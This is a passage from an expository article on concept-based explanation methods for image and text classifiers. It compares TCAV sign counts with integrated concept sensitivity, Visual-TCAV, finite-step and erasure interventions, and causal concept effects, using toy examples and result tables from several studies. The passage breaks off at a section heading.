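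In the saturated example, the zebra logit is $\min(a, 1)$ and every zebra picture has $a = 3$. From a baseline of 0, the distance is 3. The slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1/3:

$$\text{ICS} = 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$$

That is exactly how much the logit drops when the stripes are removed, while the sign-count score is 0. The method also gives the right answer for $4a - a^2$, whose slope falls from 4 at the baseline to −2 at the picture. The average slope is 1 and the score is 3. But completeness guarantees these results only because each layer has a single number, and it guarantees less for layers with more numbers.

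### What counts as "without the concept"?

Schrouff and colleagues try several baselines. The simplest is the activation of an uninformative image, such as a black, white or noisy one. A maximum-entropy baseline is a nearby activation at which the network is undecided, which for two classes means a probability of 0.5. They also start from the picture's own activation and remove some of the concept:

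$$a' = a - \lambda v$$

With this last baseline, the integral disappears. The distance moved along $v$ is $\lambda$, and the path is $a - \lambda v + t\lambda v$. By the chain rule, the output changes along it at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} h_k(a - \lambda v + t\lambda v) = \lambda\, \nabla h_k \cdot v$$

Integrating from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ shows that the average sensitivity is $\big(h_k(a) - h_k(a - \lambda v)\big)/\lambda$. Multiplying by the distance $\lambda$ leaves

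$$\text{ICS} = h_k(a) - h_k(a - \lambda v)$$

So no gradients are necessary. The analyst runs the later layers twice and subtracts. (If the vector does not have length one, the first formula for ICS gives this difference times the squared length.)

The hard part is choosing $\lambda$. For $\min(a, 1)$ at $a = 3$, the score is 0 with $\lambda = 2$ and 1 with $\lambda = 3$. Worse, a horse picture with no stripes at all gets

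$$\min(0, 1) - \min(-3, 1) = 3$$

with $\lambda = 3$, so the horse gets more credit for stripes than the zebra. Schrouff and colleagues also suggest choosing $\lambda$ separately for each picture, so that the baseline lands on the classifier's boundary between "concept" and "random". That avoids removing stripes that aren't there.

They warn that a large $\lambda$ makes every direction look relevant, and leave the tuning to future work. With probabilities, a very large $\lambda$ can even reduce the score to a sign count, which ignores the size of the sensitivity. For example, suppose a network with two classes and a linear head gives a zebra probability of 0.99. If a step towards the concept raises the zebra logit at all, removing enough of the concept drives the probability to 0, and the score approaches 0.99. If the step lowers the logit, the probability goes to 1 and the score approaches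 −0.01.

### The reversed vector gets the same score

With a fixed baseline, replacing $v$ with $-v$ changes the sign of both factors in the formula, so their product stays the same. "Stripes" and "no stripes" therefore get identical scores, whereas a sign count would usually give them different scores.

A positive score therefore doesn't mean that more of the concept raises the output. Suppose grassland lowers the zebra logit, which is $-g$, and the baseline is an average picture with $g = 1$. A zebra picture without grassland has $g = 0$, so it has moved by −1 along the vector. The slope is also −1, so the score is +1. The absence of grassland raised the logit, but an analyst who reads "grassland: +1" will probably conclude that its presence did.

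The problem is easiest to see with the maximum-entropy baseline. For the last layer of a network with two classes, Schrouff and colleagues derive

$$\text{ICS} = \cos^2\theta \times (p - 0.5)$$

where $p$ is the class probability and $\theta$ is the angle between the concept vector and the weights of the logit. At $p = 0.9$, a concept at 60 degrees to the weights and one at 120 degrees both score $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.1$, although the first raises the logit and the second lowers it.

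Putting the baseline on the classifier's boundary doesn't help, because reversing the vector leaves the boundary where it is. With a fixed $\lambda$, reversing the vector does change the score, because removing the reversed concept means adding the original one. For the other baselines, analysts should report the distance and the average slope separately, because the slope shows whether the concept raises or lowers the model's output.

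### Do the scores add up?

Completeness extends only to special sets of concepts. Suppose the zebra logit is $2s + 3g$, where $s$ is stripes and $g$ is grassland. Going from a baseline of zero to a picture with $s = 3$ and $g = 1$ raises the logit by 9.

| Concept vector | Distance | Average slope | ICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Grassland, (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Savannah scene, (0.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 3.6 | 9.36 |
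| Its perpendicular, (0.8, −0.6) | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.36 |

The first two vectors are perpendicular and span the layer, and their scores sum to 9. The same is true of the last two. Any full set of perpendicular unit vectors gives the same sum, because the scores add up to the dot product of the displacement and the average gradient. But the savannah vector alone scores more than the whole change in the logit, and "stripes" and "savannah scene" together score 15.36. Concepts that people choose are rarely perpendicular and never span a layer with thousands of dimensions, so their scores are not shares of a total. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that ICS has no upper bound, though they rarely saw values above 1.

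In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) work out when contributions sum to the output for methods that translate an activation into concept amounts and then rebuild the activation from them. If the output is a weighted sum of the concept amounts plus a constant, three standard ways of assigning credit agree, and the contributions plus the constant sum exactly to the output for the rebuilt activation. Otherwise, the curvature limits how far off the sum can be. The difference between the rebuilt and real outputs adds a further error that depends on how well the concepts reproduce the layer, which half a dozen hand-picked concepts would usually do badly.

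*Guided by Stars* (2025), which classifies time series, avoids most of this by applying integrated gradients to a layer of concept activations. Each concept is an axis of that layer, so the concepts' contributions sum to the change in output from the baseline, provided that no other information reaches the output.

### A colour that the network ignores

Schrouff and colleagues tested ICS on BARS, a set of noisy images that each contain one horizontal or vertical bar in red or green. They trained a small network to recognise the bar's orientation, and it classified every test image correctly. Recolouring the bar changed the predicted probability by only 0.001 on average, so the network practically ignored colour.

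The model still encoded colour perfectly, and the sign count was misleading. Colour passed TCAV's significance test in two of the three layers, although its sensitivities were smaller than those for orientation. Across refitted vectors, the scores for irrelevant concepts jumped between 0 and 1 instead of settling near 0.5. ICS with a black baseline stayed close to 0 for colour and was about 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones.

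They then trained a second network to recognise colour and computed contrast scores between the two networks. The ideal contrast score for a sign count is 0.5. The sign count's six medians (two concepts at three layers) were 0, 0, 1, 0.93, 0 and 1, and in five cases the 95% interval ran from 0 to 1. With ICS and a black baseline, the medians were between 0.33 and 0.56, and no interval went below 0.27. ICS has no fixed ideal value, so the medians aren't directly comparable, but only ICS reliably distinguished the two networks.

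Integrated gradients do better in the toy network with the zebra logit $3g$. There, a stripes vector tilted slightly towards grassland, (1, 0.05), got the same sign-count score as grassland. For a picture with $s = g = 1$ and a baseline of zero, the tilted vector's ICS is $1.05 \times 0.15 \approx 0.16$, while grassland's is 3. The tilt still causes an error, but relative to grassland's score, the error is now about as small as the tilt.

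### Dogs, bedrooms and three baselines

The second test used BAM, a dataset by Yang and Kim of objects pasted into scenes. The table gives median contrast scores for two of the six concepts in a ResNet-50. The concept-removed baseline used $\lambda = 100$.

| Concept and layer | Sign count | ICS, concept removed | ICS, black image | ICS, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, fourth stage | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
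| Dog, fifth stage | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Dog, last layer | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Bedroom, fourth stage | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Bedroom, fifth stage | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Bedroom, last layer | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

In the last layer, ICS gets both concepts right with every baseline, and its intervals are narrow, while most of the sign count's intervals span 0 to 1. But the ICS for "dog" is 0.75, 0.17 or 0.05 depending on the baseline, in the same network and layer. An ICS of 0.1 therefore means little unless the analyst also reports the baseline and the scores of other concepts computed from it.

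At the fourth stage, both fixed baselines make the bedroom concept look irrelevant to a scene-classification network. Classifiers could identify scenes well even in early layers, so a failure to encode scenes doesn't explain this result.

### Why wide layers give weak scores

Schrouff and colleagues blame the number of dimensions. With few concept pictures and a wide layer, many directions separate the pictures equally well, and the fitted vector can be nearly perpendicular to the one that matters. When they reduced the examples per dimension on BARS from 30 to 0.1, the contrast score fell from 45% to 15%.

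ICS is so vulnerable to a misaligned concept vector because its formula multiplies two quantities that both shrink with the misalignment. Suppose the picture's displacement from the baseline and the average gradient both point along the true stripes direction, and the fitted vector is off by an angle $\theta$. The distance and the slope along the fitted vector are each multiplied by $\cos\theta$, so the score is multiplied by $\cos^2\theta$. At 60 degrees a quarter of the effect remains, and at 84 degrees about 1%. The sign-count score would be 1 at both angles.

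For a random vector in a layer with $d$ dimensions, the average ICS is the output change divided by $d$. Irrelevant concepts therefore score close to zero, as they should, but relevant concepts with poor vectors do too. ICS thus replaces many of the count's false positives with false negatives.

Flipping the concept pictures and changing their contrast and colours gave the classifiers more examples. This raised the contrast scores in most layers with the concept-removed baseline, but only marginally with the black baseline.

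### Zebras and basketball

For ordinary photographs, Schrouff and colleagues used the last layer of an EfficientNet and a white baseline. "Striped" scored high for zebras under both sign counting and ICS. An analyst would take the sign counts for "zigzagged" (0.0002) and "dotted" (0.18) as strong opposition, but the ICS values for these two concepts overlapped with those of meaningless vectors fitted to shuffled labels. In three hand-picked photographs, the score for "striped" rose and the score for "horse" fell as the zebra filled more of the frame.

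The basketball class is the more consequential case because the sign count makes the players' perceived race appear nearly as important as the ball. The count was 1 for the ball, jersey, floor and hoop, 0.91 for race and 0.85 for gender. ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, and its scores for race and gender were indistinguishable from those of the meaningless vectors.

The null result could mean that the network isn't biased, or it could come from a poor concept vector. The classifier for race was only 75% accurate, compared with about 99% for the game concepts, so its vector was probably worse, and a poor vector reduces the ICS score in two ways. A poor vector is a less likely explanation for gender, whose classifier was 94% accurate. Schrouff and colleagues also tried a few pictures with strong minority attributes, which the network classified correctly, but they say this doesn't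 prove the absence of bias. Nobody knows the right answer for this network, so the example shows only that the two methods disagree.

### Can people use the scores?

In a user study, 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners guessed whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". One group saw no explanation, another saw ICS distributions for the whole class, and a third group saw those distributions and the scores for each image.

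| Group | Participants | Accuracy | Agreement between participants (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 27 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Class scores | 28 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Class and image scores | 23 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

Class scores alone didn't help and may have hurt slightly. Image scores helped a lot, but mostly on images the network got right. On the 11 images it got wrong, accuracy rose only from 0.68 to 0.74, which was not significant.

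I̶CS may deserve less credit than the table suggests.

 

When the network doesn't label an image "zebra", its output is usually close to its output on the white baseline, so there is little change to attribute and the scores for every concept tend to be near zero. All the scores were zero for a zebra-donkey cross, which the network did not label "zebra". Participants could therefore have guessed the prediction from the overall size of the scores without learning anything about stripes. No group saw plain concept sensitivities for each image, so the study can't show whether integration helped.

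### Paths through places where no picture goes

A baseline image meant to be uninformative may still lead the network to favor one class. On BARS, the orientation network gave a black image a 62% probability of being vertical and a white image a 100% probability. The network's output hardly changes between a white baseline and an image of a vertical bar, so by completeness the bar image's scores over a full set of vectors must sum to about zero.

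Language models have a similar problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that the choice of baseline matters more than the algorithm, because models never learn to treat the usual zero or padding vectors as missing information. It proposes using the mask token instead. Another option is to average over many baselines. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) shows that the contributions then sum to the output minus the average baseline output. For concepts, the random images used to fit the vector would be natural baselines.

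The activations between the baseline and the picture may also match no real image, just like the end of any long straight step. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes conductance as arguably the most principled version of integrated gradients for internal units. Conductance moves the input along a straight line instead and follows the resulting activations, but the intermediate inputs, such as a half-faded zebra, aren't natural pictures either.

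Schrouff and colleagues found a more troubling sign that moving along a concept vector differs from changing the concept. They moved an activation to its mirror image across the classifier's boundary, which reversed the concept label. They could then find an input that produced this activation but looked identical to the original, and the network's prediction did not change.

Even along a realistic path, integrated gradients can give a score of zero to a concept that the model needs. Let the logit be $\min(s, g)$, where $s = 1$ for stripes, $g = 3$ for grassland, and the baseline is zero for both. Since $s$ is smaller than $g$ all along the path, stripes get a score of 1 and grassland gets 0. Yet removing the grassland alone would lower the logit from 1 to 0. The concept-removed baseline with $\lambda = 3$ gives grassland the correct score of 1.

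Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and call the choice between this result and an even split "somewhat subjective". They justify the straight line by proving that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four new sets of axioms that do single out the method. These arguments don't make grassland's score of 0 a good answer to what would happen without grassland.

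### Visual-TCAV

Obadic and colleagues switch to integrated gradients, which helps with saturation, but they still report the fraction of positive values, which ignores how large the values are. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) drops the count and also shows where in the picture the network detects the concept.

Their concept vector is the difference of averages, which they average again over all positions to leave one weight per channel. At each position of a new picture, the weighted sum of the channels gives a concept map, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. They then compute integrated gradients of the class logit for every entry of the activation, starting from an activation of all zeros. The score is

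$$\sum_{\text{positions } j} M_j \sum_{\text{channels } i} p_i\, G_{ij}$$

where $M$ is the concept map, $p_i$ are the channel weights divided by the largest one, and $G$ are the integrated gradients. De Santis and colleagues set negative values to zero in all three. They also rescale $G$ so that it sums to 1 for the class whose logit rises most from the baseline, and to proportionally less for the others.

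Unlike ICS, Visual-TCAV never computes a slope along the concept vector. It credits the concept with each channel's contribution to the class, weighted by how strongly that channel responds to the concept. A concept can therefore get credit for evidence that merely shares its channels. Because the method sets negative values to zero, a concept that counts against the class looks the same as an irrelevant one.

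To test the method, De Santis and colleagues trained five small networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They added a coloured letter tag for the class to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pictures. They then showed each network pictures with the *wrong* tag. If accuracy collapsed, the network must have relied on the tags.

Visual-TCAV's scores followed the accuracy. Cucumber accuracy fell fastest, with most cucumbers misclassified as taxis, and the score for the taxi tag rose accordingly. The network trained entirely on tagged pictures had not learned the zebra tag. It classified any picture without one of the other two tags as a zebra, and Visual-TCAV correctly scored the zebra tag near zero. The sign count was right for the network trained without tags, but for the other networks it was high for both tags and objects, whatever the accuracy.

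However, the comparison put the sign count at a disadvantage. De Santis and colleagues computed the scores at the last convolutional layer, just before an averaging step. If a linear head comes next, as is usual, the sign count can only give each concept vector a score of 0 or 1. The gradient is also constant along the path, so integrating it adds nothing. Visual-TCAV's advantage in this test would then come from using the size of the contributions, and multiplying activation by gradient would have worked as well.

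A second experiment used larger networks and 49 pairs of concept and class. De Santis and colleagues gradually removed each concept's direction from the last layer and recorded the class logit. Concepts with higher scores generally had a larger effect on the logit, with an average rank correlation of 0.75 in Inception V3 and 1.00 in the other three networks. However, each class had at most three concepts, so a perfect ranking is not very hard to achieve.

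Visual-TCAV seems less sensitive to the baseline than ICS. Replacing the zero baseline with an average activation or with noise changed the scores by less than 0.03 on average, and the ranking of images barely changed. This test covered only five pairs in which the concept clearly belonged to the class, such as stripes and zebras, so it doesn't show whether scores for irrelevant concepts stay near zero. Integration can also work with few steps, since 20 gave almost the same scores as 300. In Inception V3, using 20 steps cut the time per pair from about 24 minutes to 3.5.

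*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compares Visual-TCAV and TCAV scores from real and generated concept pictures to see whether generated pictures can replace photographs. If the two sets give different scores, they aren't interchangeable, but the difference doesn't show which set gives the right answer.

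### Better attributions or better vectors?

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) builds on Visual-TCAV but replaces integrated gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the network one layer at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues had objected to this technique because it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. *ConEx* also finds its own concepts. A language model proposes them, a segmentation model cuts them out of the images, and the concept vectors come from the cut-out regions instead of whole images.

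Elisha and colleagues swapped out the parts of their method one at a time, testing on a ResNet-50. They measured how quickly the class score recovers when the pixels marked as important are revealed first (insertion) and how quickly it falls when those pixels are removed first (deletion).

| Version | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 59.21 | 8.34 |
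| With an attribution method that integrates along paths | 58.96 | 8.65 |
| With Grad-CAM, which uses plain gradients | 58.68 | 8.92 |
| With Visual-TCAV's concept vectors | 56.98 | 10.61 |

Switching from plain gradients to integrated ones made little difference, while going back to concept vectors from whole images hurt performance far more. These measures evaluate a heatmap that combines all the concepts, so they don't test whether any single concept's score is correct. But the findings are consistent with the results from wide layers, where ICS failed mainly because the concept vectors were poor.

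## Do interventions on a concept do better?

A gradient only predicts how the output would respond to a change in a concept. An analyst can instead make the change, rerun the network and compare the two outputs. The analyst can intervene on the activation by adding or removing some of the concept vector at a chosen layer and rerunning the layers after it, or intervene on the input by editing a picture or text so that it has or lacks the concept and rerunning the whole network.

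An intervention on the activation measures how the later layers respond to a direction, which may differ from how the network responds to the concept. In the layer that mixed stripes with brightness, the classifier's vector was (1, −1) and the logit was $x_1 + 2x_2$. A step of any length along that vector lowers the logit, but painting more stripes on the picture moves the activation along (1, 0) and raises the logit. Editing the picture requires no concept vector, because the earlier layers compute the new activation, but the analyst has to find or make a picture that differs only in its stripes.

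### A finite step along the concept vector

Pfau and colleagues keep the concept vector but replace the derivative with a step of length $\alpha$, usually 10:

$$s(x) = p_k(f(x) + \alpha v) - p_k(f(x))$$

Here $p_k$ is the class probability that the later layers compute from an activation. For a whole class, they go back to counting signs:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : s(x) \ge 0\}|}{|X_k|} - 0.5$$

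The neutral value is now 0 and the extremes are −0.5 and 0.5. A change of 0.001 still counts as much as a change of 0.5. This formula also counts a change of zero as a vote in favour, whereas TCAV counts it as a vote against. In the toy network whose zebra logit was $3g$, stripes would therefore get the highest possible score instead of the lowest. With a linear head, the step changes the logit by the same amount for every picture, and Pfau and colleagues note that a fixed vector again gets an extreme score.

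The changes for individual images are more informative. To test them, Pfau and colleagues trained a network to find cancer in images of lymph-node tissue, after raising the contrast of the cancerous images so that contrast became a clue. They then changed the contrast of test images by 3% and recorded how much each prediction moved. At an early layer, TCAV put only 45% of image pairs in the right order of sensitivity, slightly worse than guessing. The finite step did far better:

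| Step length | Average change in probability | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 91% |

The results of Pfau and colleagues don't seem to support their conclusion that TCAV's linear approximation fails even for small changes. A step of 0.1 is nearly a derivative, and it already orders 81% of the pairs correctly. The average change also grows in proportion to the step up to a length of 10, as it would if the response were linear. Nonlinearity therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the improvement. Their version of TCAV scored each image by the cosine between the gradient and the concept vector, which discards the gradient's length. An image that the network classifies with near certainty has a very short probability gradient, which the cosine doesn't reflect. Keeping the size of the derivative would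 probably have closed much of the gap without any finite step.

The method did less well on pictures of clothes with artificial textures, where it ordered 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 53% for TCAV. A step along one vector cannot reproduce a change that takes a different direction in each picture. Pfau and colleagues tested how much of the change in activations a single direction could capture when they edited the texture. By their measure, it captured 24 to 44%, depending on the layer, compared with 37 to 84% for changes in contrast.

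### Removing the direction

Adding a concept doesn't reveal what the concept has already contributed. If the zebra logit is $\min(a, 1)$ and $a = 3$, more stripes change nothing, whatever the length of the step. The alternative is to project the concept out:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v$$

Here $a$ is the whole activation and $v$ has length one. The new activation has no component along $v$, and the difference between the outputs from the original and new activations is the concept's estimated effect.

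However, zero may not represent the concept's absence. LEACE, a widely used erasure method from 2023, removes everything a linear classifier could use to detect the concept while changing the activations as little as possible. It doesn't change the average activation, so each picture ends up with the average amount of the concept. Suppose the average amount of stripes in the data is 1. The next table shows the logit with more stripes minus the logit with fewer, for a zebra picture with $a = 3$.

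| Zebra logit | Add stripes (3 to 4) | Erase to the average (3 to 1) | Remove all stripes (3 to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(a, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $4a - a^2$ | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| $3g$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only complete removal distinguishes the two networks that use stripes from the one that doesn't. Erasing to the average also adds stripes to pictures that had none.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested LEACE on models that read a patient's description of their symptoms and name the disease. They generated a second version of each description with a symptom changed, and treated the difference between the model's two predictions as the true effect. One of their measures is how often a method puts the effects of two changes in the right order. LEACE was right 46% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. Looking up similar descriptions that had the desired symptom value, and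 comparing the model's predictions for those, was right 75% of the time.

LEACE did somewhat better at ranking symptoms by their average effect over the whole dataset, putting 62% of pairs in the right order. ConceptSHAP, which divides credit for a model's performance among concepts, ordered 33% correctly using concept vectors made as in TCAV. Because ConceptSHAP doesn't count gradient signs, this result isn't evidence about sign counting. It does suggest that a better way of calculating scores can't make up for unsuitable vectors.

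Toker and colleagues used LEACE only for symptoms because a symptom can be absent. The concepts in their other datasets include gender and occupation, and it is unclear what removing gender from a job application would produce. An edit avoids this problem by replacing one value with another.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the quantity that an edited input measures. For a concept $C$ that is present (1) or absent (0), an image $I$ and a classifier output $F$,

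$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[F(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[F(I) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images, and $do(C = 1)$ means setting the concept to "present" while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. Without the $do$, the formula would compare images that happen to have the concept with images that happen to lack it. If bicycles usually appear near cars, images with cars would get higher bicycle scores even from a network that ignores cars. Editing the cars out would show that they have no effect on the score.

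This concept effect is in the same units as the output, so an effect of 0.3 on a probability means a change of 30 percentage points. It is still an average, so positive and negative effects can cancel.

Goyal and colleagues measured the effect of colour exactly, using red and green bars like those in BARS and a network that had to name each bar's orientation. They varied how often red bars were horizontal in the training data, then recoloured the bars in test pictures and recorded the change in output. For comparison, the table also gives the average output for one colour minus the average for the other, without recolouring.

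| Share of red bars: horizontal / vertical | True effect of colour | Plain comparison | Sign-count score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | not reported | 0 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 90% / 10% | 0 | not reported | 1.0 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

When 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red, the network learned to ignore colour, yet its sign-count score was 1.0. The score was also 1.0 for the network where recolouring changed the output by 0.58.

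### Was it the correlation?

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and orientation distorted TCAV's scores. This correlation explains the plain comparison. A perfect classifier that ignored colour would give a difference of $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ in the second row, close to the reported 0.21.

The sign count has a second possible explanation. Schrouff and colleagues later found, on the same kind of bars, that scores for irrelevant concepts jumped between 0 and 1 when they refitted the vector. A fixed correlation in the data should push the score the same way each time, so it can't explain these jumps. If irrelevant concepts tend to score near 0 or 1 anyway, a single score of 1.0 is weak evidence of anything.

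The two explanations are compatible because in both, the colour vector tilts towards one orientation, just as the stripes vector tilted towards grassland. Suppose the colour vector is the difference between the averages of 50 red bars and 50 green ones. Even if the data are balanced, one colour will contain a few more horizontal bars by chance, and the difference between the two colours' shares of horizontal bars has a standard deviation of 0.10. If the network depends only on orientation, the score is then equally likely to be 0 or 1.

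In the 60/40 data, the expected tilt is 0.2, and its sign matches that of the correlation in about 98% of samples. In the 90/10 data, the expected tilt is 0.8, and the signs practically always match. Correlation therefore determines which extreme the score goes to, but counting signs can produce an extreme score even without correlation. Averaging the sensitivities instead of counting their signs would at least make the 60/40 error a quarter of the 90/10 error.

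The balanced network is the best evidence on this point, but it is ambiguous. Goyal and colleagues say that TCAV scored the importance of colour as zero, "as we would expect". If that zero is a raw sign count, it is the lowest possible score, and a neutral score would have been 0.5. If they rescaled the score so that zero meant "no influence", the result supports their explanation. They don't say which it was, and they don't report the number of refits or the spread of the scores.

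The other datasets are less useful for separating the explanations because colour or its equivalent had some effect there. The scores follow the correlation rather closely. With a 60/40 split, the score was 0.72 for a pasted object in bathroom scenes and 0.76 for blonde hair in portraits, almost the same as for the bars, although the effects were 0.13 and about 0.05.

### Letting a generator do the editing

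Recolouring a bar is easy, but nobody can replace every male doctor in a photograph collection with a female doctor in the same clothes and posture. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained variational autoencoders to generate the replacement pictures. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into a picture. Both also receive the picture's class and whether it has the concept.

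They made pairs in two ways. In the first, they drew a random code and decoded it twice, once with the concept label on and once with it off. In the second, they encoded a real picture and decoded it with the label reversed, which also gives an estimate for that picture.

| Data and split | True effect | Random codes | Codes from real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60/40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
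| Bars, 99/1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Bars, 99/50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Pasted object, 60/40 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Pasted object, 99/1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Pasted object, 95/5 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

Random codes gave good estimates throughout. Codes from real pictures missed about half of the effect in the strongly biased data and nearly all of it in the third row, possibly because such a code still contains some of the colour, so reversing the label doesn't fully recolour the bar.

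For blonde hair, the order reversed. The network was trained on data where 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blonde. The estimated effect on the predicted gender was 0.51 with codes from real pictures and 0.59 with random codes, compared with a reference value of 0.52. But the reference came from another generator, StarGAN, because no exact edits exist for photographs of faces. Agreement with it therefore does not rule out an error that both generators share.

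A generator may learn the same correlations as the classifier. If cars and bicycles always occur together, a request for a bicycle may also produce a car. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks: changing the class should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless random label should have none. On coloured digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a possible 0.2 or so, and changing the random label had an effect of 0.003. A generator that fails these checks is probably no use, but one that passes could still add a car when only a bicycle is requested.

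### Restaurant reviews with human edits

People can also write the edits. *CEBaB* started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid crowdworkers to change what each said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, while keeping the rest the same. A worker might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint, or delete any mention of it. This produced 15,089 texts in all. Each text then received five separate judgements, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the worker had achieved the intended change.

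The benchmark's models predict a rating from one to five stars. The true effect of an edit is the difference between the model's outputs before and after the edit, a list of five numbers. An explanation method is given only the original review and has to predict that list. The cosine error measures how wrong the prediction is in direction, the size error measures how wrong it is in magnitude, and the distance error combines the two. The table gives the results for BERT.

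| Method | Cosine error | Size error | Distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Another review with the desired labels | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Regression on the four concepts | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Concept projected out (INLP) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| TCAV, raw sensitivities | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The simple baseline, in the second row, takes the model's output for a different real review that has the labels the edit would have produced, and subtracts the model's output for the original review. Most methods did worse than this baseline. INLP, which repeatedly fits a linear classifier for the concept and projects out its direction, was about as good as the baseline at predicting the direction of the effect but worse than random at predicting its size. With GPT-2 as the model, even INLP's cosine error was 1.00.

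*CEBaB* used raw sensitivities for TCAV instead of counting signs. This kept the magnitudes, but the direction of TCAV's predictions was still no better than chance.

Part of this failure comes from what the benchmark measures. For a given review, TCAV gives the same list of sensitivities for "food" whether the edit makes the food better or worse. If the list points the right way for one edit, it points exactly the wrong way for the opposite edit. Over equal numbers of both, the cosine error averages 1 however good the gradients are. The baseline and the regression were both given the change the worker had made, and *CEBaB* cites this as a reason for their better results. INLP wasn't given the change, but the effect of projecting a concept out depends on what the review contained. Removing an opinion of the food should lower the rating of a review that praised the food and raise the rating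 of one that complained about it.

The size error is harder to excuse. A method that always predicted "no effect" would have size and distance errors that both equal the average size of the true effects. TCAV's errors, 0.78 and 0.82, are nearly equal, so its predictions were probably close to zero. A sensitivity is the change per unit of distance along the concept vector. To estimate an effect, it has to be multiplied by the distance between a good and a bad review of the food, which nobody had done.

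### Later results on the benchmark

The early methods made no use of the edited reviews in the training data. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained a second network on them. This network receives the original review plus a marker for the desired change, such as "food becomes negative", and learns to predict the first network's output for the edited review. For BERT, it reduced the best earlier result from any method on each measure from 0.59 to 0.35 for cosine error, from 0.44 to 0.24 for size error and from 0.74 to 0.45 for distance error.

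Human edits are scarce outside this benchmark, so Wu and colleagues also trained the second network on pairs of unedited reviews that differed in only one of the four concepts. The errors rose to 0.46, 0.39 and 0.63, but were still lower than those of all earlier methods. Asking GPT-3 to rewrite the review, with human edits as examples, did almost as well as the trained network in most cases and required no training.

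Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, also found that rewriting by a language model gave the best explanations on *CEBaB*. Because rewriting every text is slow and expensive, they also developed a method that looks up the most similar existing text with the desired concept. It was up to 1,000 times faster and beat earlier lookup methods. They argue that an explanation should at least rank concepts correctly by their effect. They prove that approximate edits achieve this if the model's average output for them equals its average output under the true intervention, which is a demanding condition for any rewriting method.

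Toker and colleagues found the opposite on their three datasets, which cover job applications, interviews with nurses, and symptoms. Rewriting texts with a language model put 49% of pairs of changes in the right order. Looking up similar texts, with similarity judged by a network trained on the same prediction task, put 74% in the right order. They suspect that rewriting had looked good on *CEBaB* because crowdworkers and language models both make small edits to an existing text, so the benchmark favored methods that imitate human editing.

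Their own reference texts are instead generated from a causal model, which specifies which concepts depend on which, and a language model that turns the concept values into text. When they change a concept, everything that depends on it changes too. In one interview, changing a nurse's gender also moved the nurse from the psychiatric department to intensive care. The measured effect then includes the effect of the new department, which an edit to gender alone would exclude. At least part of the disagreement therefore arises because the two methods measure different effects. A small edit is the right tool for the narrower question of whether stripes themselves push a network towards "zebra".

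### What an edit costs

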